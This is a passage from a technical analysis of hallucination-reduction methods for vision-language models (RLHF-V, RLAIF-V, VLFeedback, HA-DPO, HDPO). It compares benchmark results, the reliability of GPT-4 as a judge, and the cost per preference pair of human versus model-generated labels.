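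The projects also used different amounts of data. VLFeedback's 80,258 prompts are nearly 60 times RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections, but RLHF-V achieved the larger reductions. RLAIF-V collected new labels in each of its four rounds, while the other projects collected theirs once.

The prompts also differ. HA-DPO, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V trained on image descriptions, the task in Object HalBench, while VLFeedback covers a much wider range of tasks and rates responses on more than faithfulness. Silkie's small improvement on hallucination tests may therefore reflect VLFeedback's broader goal rather than inaccurate ratings from GPT-4V.

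Grouping results under "human labels" can hide large differences in how useful the labels are for training. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of human labels, 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate about as much as 2,200 preference labels from LLaVA-RLHF.

### Silkie's and HA-DPO's own tests

Li and colleagues tested Silkie mainly on general ability. On MME, it improved most at reading text, recognizing artworks, reasoning about code and translating. It improved less at recognizing colors and positions, which models often hallucinate.

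Some of these gains might be possible without preference labels. Li and colleagues also list a version of Qwen-VL-Chat fine-tuned on ShareGPT4V, a set of captions written by GPT-4V. It scored 1527.4 on the perception half of MME, close to Silkie's 1539.6. It barely improved on MM-Vet, scoring 45.9 against Silkie's 49.9, so the preference labels seem to have added more there.

For HA-DPO, Zhao and colleagues trained three VLMs and tested them on POPE and on descriptions of 200 images. The POPE results are for objects chosen at random. The last column below gives the share of sentences in the descriptions that GPT-4 judged hallucinated.

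| Base model | POPE accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 51.13% → 86.13% | 98.66% → 42.20% | 47.3% → 44.4% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 88.70% → 89.83% | 55.23% → 46.23% | 51.2% → 49.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 89.60% → 90.53% | 51.06% → 47.13% | 36.7% → 34.0% |

MiniGPT-4's 35-point gain on POPE is the most striking number in the paper, but it mostly reflects how the model answered before training. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. If $A$ is the accuracy and $Y$ the share of "yes" answers, the model says "yes" to these fractions of the questions:

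$$\text{present objects: } Y + A - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{absent objects: } Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Before training, MiniGPT-4 said "yes" to 99.8% of the questions about present objects and 97.5% of those about absent ones. Afterward the figures were 78.3% and 6.1%. Saying "no" more often at random would have left the accuracy at 50%, so the model learned to answer differently for present and absent objects. It could probably already recognize many of the objects, and training mainly stopped it from answering "yes" to everything. The model also began answering "no" for about a fifth of the present objects.

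This change barely carried over to MiniGPT-4's descriptions, where the share of hallucinated sentences fell by 2.9 points. If the 200 descriptions contain about 850 sentences, as the average length in Zhao and colleagues' smaller check suggests, each drop in the last column is about one standard error. But all three models improved, so there is probably a small real effect.

The results on MME, which also asks yes/no questions, follow the same pattern. MiniGPT-4's total rose from 932 to 1326. LLaVA 1.5, which had no strong tendency to say "yes", lost 8 points on perception and 42 on cognition.

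GPT-4 used Visual Genome annotations both to label HA-DPO's training data and to score the descriptions in the test. A hallucination that GPT-4 tends to miss could therefore remain in the preferred responses and go undetected in the test. GPT-4 might also give higher scores to models that leave out real objects the annotations don't mention, although the extra human-written facts in the test reduce this risk.

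AMBER provides a check that doesn't depend on GPT-4. According to Fu and colleagues, HA-DPO lowered the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.1% to 29.9%. The share of annotated objects mentioned also fell, from 51.8% to 49.7%, so a little of the improvement may come from describing less. HA-DPO did not help when Fu and colleagues put false statements about the image into the prompt. The hallucination rate was then 85.1% without HA-DPO and 86.1% with it.

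### VLFeedback and HA-DPO on one base model

Fu and colleagues list results for several kinds of preference training on LLaVA 1.5 7B, including VLFeedback and HA-DPO. These results share a base model, which was the largest difference between Silkie and HA-DPO in the first table.

| Training of LLaVA 1.5 7B | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 14.2% | 86.1% |
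| VLFeedback | 40.3% | 13.2% | 83.7% |
| HA-DPO | 37.2% | 10.0% | 86.9% |
| POVID | 35.2% | 8.3% | 86.9% |
| HDPO | 16.6% | 5.1% | 86.8% |

HA-DPO has better scores than VLFeedback in every column, but the tests may have used different prompts, length limits or images, because Fu and colleagues copied the VLFeedback and POVID rows from another paper. Even if the tests matched, the gap in CHAIR<sub>s</sub> between 40.3% and 37.2% could easily be chance, because the standard error for 500 images is about two points.

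The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. POVID scores slightly better than HA-DPO here, but *RLAIF-V* reports it well behind on Object HalBench, with hallucinations in 48.1% of responses against 39.9% for HA-DPO.

HDPO, Fu and colleagues' own method, had by far the lowest hallucination rates of these. Its preferred responses are GPT-4V captions and corrected descriptions from HA-DPO. Its rejected responses were generated by LLaVA under conditions designed to cause errors, such as hiding the parts of the image that receive the most attention. The labels were therefore made without comparing finished responses. The trained model still mentioned 50.2% of AMBER's annotated objects, compared with 51.8% before training.

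This result complicates the explanation that RLHF-V did poorly on LLaVA 1.5 because its pairs combined responses from different writers. Most HDPO pairs also combine responses from two writers, yet they worked well. In about a quarter of them, the rejected response begins with the same text as the preferred one, which may have helped. The deliberate errors may also be so frequent that they outweigh differences in style.

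### Reliability of GPT-4's scores

Yu and colleagues concluded in *RLHF-V* that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the text it received about each image was incomplete, so they had people judge the answers instead. In *RLAIF-V*, they returned to using GPT-4 as the judge. Four models appear in both papers, so readers can compare the human and GPT-4 judgments.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, judged by people | Judged by GPT-4 |
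|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 31.3% | 28.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1% | 38.5% |
| RLHF-V | 52.1% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6% | 62.5% |

GPT-4 found fewer hallucinations than people did for every model, but the difference was much larger for Qwen-VL-Chat. People judged Qwen-VL-Chat and RLHF-V equally faithful, while GPT-4 put Qwen-VL-Chat 12.5 points ahead. The two papers may have used different responses or versions of the model, which could explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement is twice as large as Silkie's improvement over Qwen-VL-Chat, which GPT-4 measured as a drop in hallucination rate from 38.5% to 32.3%.

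Scores also vary between papers that both use GPT-4. Li and colleagues report that Silkie gained 0.13 points on MMHal-Bench, while *RLAIF-V* reports a gain of 0.43 points (from 2.76 to 3.19), although both nominally compare the same two models on the same benchmark.

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB to get more reliable scores. It has 120 images with three instructions each, covering eight skills, including fine-grained perception, reading text, creative writing and logical reasoning. GPT-4 compares each response with GPT-4V's response to the same instruction. GPT-4 gives one verdict on trustworthiness, based on the number of hallucinations, and one on overall quality. A model that matches GPT-4V therefore scores 50%.

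People accepted 96 verdicts on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Both figures are probably higher than if people had judged the responses first, because they saw each verdict and only had to agree or disagree.

Yu and colleagues didn't trust GPT-4V to judge RefoMB, but GPT-4V wrote the first drafts of the benchmark's reference descriptions. If the people checking those drafts missed an error, GPT-4 would count the same error in GPT-4V's responses as true, which would favor GPT-4V.

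The instructions to GPT-4 may cause other errors. GPT-4 is told that the reference description contains everything in the image, so it may treat a true detail as a hallucination if the description omits it. It is also promised an imaginary $100,000 tip for each additional hallucination it finds, which could encourage false alarms. Counting hallucinations also favors short answers.

### The claim of surpassing GPT-4V

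*RLAIF-V* claims "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness" in its title. The table below compares both models with GPT-4V. For the last column, the 12B model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest average DPO log ratio per token.

Preference training raises the log ratio of responses that resemble the preferred ones, so the trained model can also score responses. Dividing this ratio by the number of tokens counters its bias toward short responses. In a test with 64 responses from LLaVA 1.5 7B, the chosen responses were 7.7 words shorter than average without the division and 3.9 words longer with it.

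| Test | GPT-4V | RLAIF-V 7B | RLAIF-V 12B | RLAIF-V 12B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | 13.6% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| MHumanEval, responses with a hallucination | 45.9% | 44.5% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination | 28.1% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| MMHal-Bench, score | 3.49 | 2.95 | 3.15 | 3.44 |
| AMBER yes/no accuracy | 83.4% | 76.8% | 88.0% | – |
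| RefoMB test set, trustworthiness | 50.0% | 44.4% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| RefoMB test set, overall | 50.0% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| MMStar, general ability | 50.4% | 35.4% | 40.9% | – |

The claim doesn't hold for the 7B model. Its leads over GPT-4V on Object HalBench and MHumanEval are small enough to be due to chance, and it did worse on every other benchmark.

The evidence is stronger for the 12B model, whose lead over GPT-4V on Object HalBench is about four standard errors. It also beat GPT-4V on AMBER, but OmniLMM had already done so before preference training, with 86.5%, so the labels can't explain all of that result.

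RLAIF-V's 15-response lead over GPT-4V on MHumanEval is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors. GPT-4V's score is identical to the one in *RLHF-V*, so Yu and colleagues probably reused the earlier judgments. If different people judged the RLAIF-V responses more leniently, that could explain part of the lead.

On RefoMB, the 12B model's trustworthiness averages 55.7% over the development and test sets, about two standard errors above parity with GPT-4V. Its test-set trustworthiness is higher than OmniLMM's for reasoning about relations (56.6% against 35.5%) and fine-grained perception (65.6% against 54.1%), but not for reading text (32.1% against 33.9%), where GPT-4V remained clearly more trustworthy.

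GPT-4V did better than the 12B model on both MMHal-Bench measures when the 12B model gave one response per question. With the best of 16 responses, the 12B model had a slightly lower hallucination rate than GPT-4V (26.0% against 28.1%), a difference of two questions. GPT-4V's answers were not selected from multiple responses in this way.

The largest gap is in overall quality on RefoMB, where GPT-4 chose GPT-4V's response over RLAIF-V 12B's about three times out of four. MiniGemini, a 34B open model without any of this preference training, scored 38.1% overall, compared with 25.9% for RLAIF-V 12B. Its trustworthiness score was lower than RLAIF-V 12B's, at 48.1%. It would be more precise to say that RLAIF-V 12B hallucinated less than GPT-4V on several tests but usually gave less useful answers.

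Later work has made RLAIF-V's lead over GPT-4V less impressive. Yu and colleagues already described hallucination of common objects as mostly eliminated. In 2025, SENTINEL reached a hallucination rate of 4.3% on Object HalBench, about the same as RLAIF-V 12B, despite starting from the much weaker LLaVA 1.5 7B. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4V, so the lead doesn't show how RLAIF-V would compare with proprietary models from 2025 or 2026.

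### Labels in publicly released general models

OmniLMM 12B allows a rare comparison of human and open-model labels on one strong base model. Without human feedback, 10.9% of the objects it mentioned on Object HalBench were hallucinated. The rate was 4.5% for the public version, which Yu and colleagues trained on human feedback with the RLHF-V method. In *RLAIF-V*, training the version without human feedback on its own labels reduced its rate to 2.9%. The model's own labels did slightly better, but the two papers report these results separately and probably used different amounts of training data.

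The MiniCPM-V series provides less evidence. Yu and colleagues tried OmniLMM's labels on two models in the series that already existed, so the experiment doesn't show which labels the developers used for the public versions.

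## What the labels cost

If two label sources lead to similar models, the choice between them may depend on price. RLAIF-V reports GPU time, VLFeedback reports API charges, and LLaVA-RLHF reports payments to workers, so comparing their costs per preference pair requires assuming some prices.

The estimates below assume \$2 an hour for an A100, the type of GPU used for RLAIF-V, and \$10 an hour for human work. Yu and colleagues paid about \$10 an hour for the image descriptions in RefoMB, and hired only people whose English matched a TOEFL score of at least 110. The GPU price is illustrative, and at \$4 an hour every GPU cost below would double.

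| Labels | Published figures | Assumptions | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model (RLAIF-V 7B) | 384 GPU-hours for at most 32,000 pairs | \$2 per GPU-hour | 2.4 cents, including responses |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback), Li and colleagues' figure | \$0.004 per prompt, 4.8 pairs per prompt | None | 0.08 cents, without responses |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback), estimated from text length | Guidelines and sample ratings | Token counts and prices, time to write responses | 1.1 cents, including responses |
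| Human choices (LLaVA-RLHF) | \$3,000 for 10,000 choices | None | 30 cents, without responses |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments per response | Five minutes each at \$10 an hour | 83 cents, without responses |

### GPU time for the open model

Data collection for RLAIF-V 7B took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100s, or 384 GPU-hours. Yu and colleagues' wording suggests that this covers all four rounds, which would make the total cost \$768 at \$2 per GPU-hour. If the rounds produced the maximum of 32,000 pairs, each pair took 43 GPU-seconds and cost 2.4 cents. Ties and the length filter may have left fewer pairs, and with 20,000, each would have cost 3.8 cents.

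These figures cover both writing and labeling the responses, which Yu and colleagues don't report separately. Data collection for the 12B model took 50 hours, even though its labeler had 12 billion parameters instead of 34 billion. The model that wrote the responses was larger, which may have canceled out the time saved by the smaller labeler.

The model that splits responses into claims needed its own training. Collecting training examples from Llama 3 70B took 1.2 hours on the same kind of machine, and fine-tuning Llama 3 8B took another half hour. This adds about \$27, and other projects can reuse the fine-tuned model.

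The public RLAIF-V dataset is larger than the data from this run. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists it at 83,000 examples, with responses from three models. Dividing the run's 384 GPU-hours by 83,000 would therefore understate the GPU time per label.

### API charges for GPT-4V

For the 2024 version of VLFeedback, Li and colleagues report a cost of \$0.0003 for each rating of a response on one scale. Each prompt had four responses rated on three scales, so the ratings cost about \$0.004 per prompt, or about \$330 for all 82,385 prompts. They put all of a prompt's responses and scales into one request, so they paid for the image and guidelines only once per prompt. The dataset contains 399,400 pairs, so each pair cost less than a tenth of a cent.

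This figure seems too low. The rating guidelines are about 500 words long, and GPT-4V also writes a reason for each of its 12 ratings. Li and colleagues publish four rated responses, for which these reasons average 83 words per response. A typical request, including the image and the responses, might use 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At an assumed 2023 price of \$10 per million input tokens and \$30 per million output tokens, each request would cost 3 cents, and the whole dataset about \$2,500.

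Neither figure includes generating the responses. If each of the four responses took ten GPU-seconds, generating them would add 2.2 cents, bringing the total to 5.2 cents per prompt. RLAIF-V cost 4.8 cents per prompt, so the two methods may have cost about the same. GPT-4V looks cheaper per pair because VLFeedback uses nearly five pairs per prompt and RLAIF-V uses at most two. The additional pairs add little information, since they all come from the same four average ratings.

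With a newer proprietary model, the same job would take about 124 million input tokens and 41 million output tokens, assuming tokens are counted the same way. At illustrative prices of \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens, this would cost about \$660. If the model also generated 2,000 billed reasoning tokens per request, the total would rise to about \$2,300. Smaller models can be much cheaper. *Re-Align* (2025) reports spending about \$90 to build its preference dataset with GPT-4o mini.

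A proprietary model could also check one claim at a time, as the open model does in RLAIF-V. Suppose each of four responses contains ten claims, and each claim needs its own request of 520 input tokens, including the image. At \$2 per million tokens, the input would cost 4.2 cents per prompt, about five times as much as rating the four whole responses at the same prices. Putting all the claims from a response into one request would avoid most of this cost, but the answers could then influence one another.

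### Payments for human labels

Sun and colleagues paid \$3,000 for 10,000 choices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, or 30 cents each. Li and colleagues list 50 cents for the same labels, but they also say that GPT-4V cost 1/45 as much as human annotation, which would put a human choice at 18 cents. The 30-cent figure is the most reliable because Sun and colleagues paid for the labels.

At \$10 an hour, 30 cents pays for 108 seconds, in which a worker has to study the image, read the conversation and two responses, and compare their errors. In one example from the instructions, the answer depends on whether a cat's front paws are under its chest or in front of it. The published label for this example contradicts the explanation. Response 1 is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, Response 1 has the error and Response 2 is accurate. This may only be a misprint,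 but it shows how easily someone can mark the wrong response.

Correcting a response takes longer than choosing between two, because the annotator must check every statement, find the right answer and write it down, while a choice can be made as soon as one response is clearly worse. If a correction takes five minutes, it costs 83 cents, and RLHF-V's 1,400 corrected responses would cost about \$1,200. That is 31 cents per corrected segment, almost the same as one choice in LLaVA-RLHF.

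An annotator also provides more information by correcting a response than by choosing between two. The choice carries at most one bit, while marking ten statements as true or false can carry up to ten, and the replacement text adds more.

Corrections seem to be worth the additional work, since 200 of them worked about as well as 2,200 choices in one experiment. At these prices, the corrections would cost \$167 and the choices \$660. The 200 corrections would remain cheaper until each took about 20 minutes.

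Marking errors without correcting them falls between the two in cost. For M-HalDetect, introduced in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), Gunjal and colleagues showed annotators four responses per image, so each annotator could study the image once for all four. They also let annotators leave a few words unmarked in sentences with many segments. At an assumed three minutes per response, the 16,000 annotations would cost \$8,000.

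MM-RLHF is larger still, with 120,000 human-labeled examples according to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*. Labeling them at LLaVA-RLHF's price would cost \$36,000. The actual cost was probably higher, because the dataset includes video and math and its annotations are more detailed.

Accurate human labels have probably become harder to obtain as VLMs have improved. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in captions, says that current models' hallucinations are often subtle and hard to notice at first glance. Its organizers monitored annotators throughout and replaced those who fell below the required standard. Such checks raise the price of each label in the final dataset.

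HA-DPO's labels also depend on human work, the region descriptions in Visual Genome, which someone else had already paid for. If Visual Genome has 50 descriptions per image and each took 20 seconds to write, the 100,000 descriptions for HA-DPO's 2,000 images would have taken 556 hours, worth about \$5,600. That is about 93 cents for each of the 6,000 examples that *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* lists for HA-DPO, three times the price of a LLaVA-RLHF choice. Counting the roughly 10,000 additional pairs made from questions would lower it to 35 cents. Using the method on images outside Visual Genome would require paying for new descriptions.

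### Costs beyond the price per pair

Labels can become less useful as the model being trained changes. Collecting fresh responses and labels for up to 8,000 pairs takes RLAIF-V about 12 hours and \$192 per round. At the rate above, human choices on 8,000 pairs would cost \$2,400 and take 240 hours of work. Partly because they considered repeated human feedback too expensive, Sun and colleagues gave their reward model extra facts instead.

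A new model doesn't always need new labels. OmniLMM's labels reduced hallucination in four other VLMs, so a project can spread their cost over several models. RLHF-V's corrections worked less well on LLaVA 1.5, and Yu and colleagues argue that human corrections are too expensive to collect for each model.

Training on labels can cost more than collecting them. Training on VLFeedback took up to 20 hours on 16 A100s, or \$640 at the assumed price, which is nearly twice what Li and colleagues say the labels cost. Training RLAIF-V 7B took 48 GPU-hours, or \$96, so most of its cost came from collecting the data.

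Legal restrictions can make labels unusable for some projects. Providers of proprietary models often forbid customers to train competing models on the output, so a company has to check the current terms before using one as a labeler. Using an open labeler doesn't completely avoid the problem. The LLaVA models were trained on conversations that GPT-4 wrote, and *Re-Align* notes that anyone using this data should follow OpenAI's policy as well as the data's open license.

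Human labels can have license restrictions too. The released M-HalDetect annotations are only for noncommercial use, according to *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (2024), so a company that wanted similar labels for a product might have to pay for new ones.

Labels from any of these sources also need an audit, in which people check a sample by hand. To measure a strict accuracy of about 90% to within three points, the auditors would need about 385 pairs in which one response is better. If a third of all pairs are ties, the sample has to contain about 580 pairs.

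One checker per pair is not enough. When Li and colleagues repeated their human check on 200 pairs for the 2024 paper, people agreed with each other on only 76% of them, and with GPT-4V equally often. If all errors were independent, people and GPT-4V would each be right about 86% of the time, and the majority of three such checkers would be right about 95% of the time. At three minutes per check, this audit would cost \$870, more than RLAIF-V's entire data collection.

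### What \$1,000 buys

The effective-sample rule makes it possible to compare price and accuracy together. If a pair costs $c$ and its label has a flip rate of $e$, the cost of the equivalent of one correctly labeled pair is

$$\frac{c}{(1-2e)^2}$$

The table applies this rule to a budget of \$1,000 for each source. It assumes no ties and counts two pairs per prompt for GPT-4V, to match the open model. The flip rate for the open model is the earlier estimate for LLaVA-NeXT 34B. The rate for GPT-4V and human choices comes from the 76% agreement, and the rate for corrections is a guess.

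| Labels | Cost per pair | Pairs bought | Assumed flip rate | Equivalent number of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 2.4 cents | 41,700 | 5% | 33,800 |
| GPT-4V, estimated price | 2.6 cents | 38,300 | 14% | 19,900 |
| Human choices | 30 cents | 3,300 | 14% | 1,700 |
| Human corrections | 83 cents | 1,200 | 2% | 1,100 |

The last row undervalues corrections because the rule counts each one as a single choice. If a correction is worth 11 human choices, as the comparison of 200 corrections with 2,200 choices suggests, then 1,200 corrections equal about 6,800 correct pairs. That is four times as many as the human choices provide, but only a fifth as many as the open model provides.

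It is uncertain which of the two models is the better value. At Li and colleagues' price for GPT-4V, \$1,000 would buy about 76,000 pairs, equivalent to 39,500 correct ones, and GPT-4V would be the better value. At the higher estimated price, the open model is the better value unless an A100 costs more than about \$7 an hour. The comparison also depends on the assumed flip rates, which come from different kinds of pairs.

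The open model's advantage over people is much larger. If its errors were random, it could mislabel almost 40% of the pairs before human choices became better value, or about 30% before corrections did. With a budget of \$1,000, an \$870 audit of the open model's labels would leave \$130, enough for 5,400 pairs, equivalent to 4,400 correct ones. That is still more than the full \$1,000 would buy in unaudited human choices.

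Human labels are better value when the open model makes systematic errors, because a small set of human corrections can counter those errors, while more labels from the same model can't.

The same is true when images are scarce. A project with only 1,000 suitable images can't use 41,700 pairs, but it could have people correct one response per image for \$833. If the images are private, hiring outside annotators may be impossible, but the project could run an open model on its own machines without sending the images to anyone else.

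The rule also works only if more pairs keep helping at a predictable rate, which may not be true. Li and colleagues found that Silkie's general ability hardly changed when they trained on less than a fifth of VLFeedback. Its MM-Vet score was 45.1 with a fifth of the data and 49.9 with all of it. The 38,300 GPT-4V pairs in the table would come from 23% of VLFeedback's prompts, just over a fifth. SENTINEL, by contrast, nearly eliminated hallucinated objects on Object HalBench with 8,600 pairs, so a project with a similarly narrow goal might gain little from buying 40,000.

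A project can also split its budget between open-model labels and human corrections. For example, \$400 would buy about 16,700 open-model pairs, and the other \$600 would pay for 720 human corrections to the kinds of claims the open model most often gets wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a similar approach for text models, in which a language model labels the data and people then correct selected examples. It reports matching the quality of fully human-labeled data with less than half the human work.
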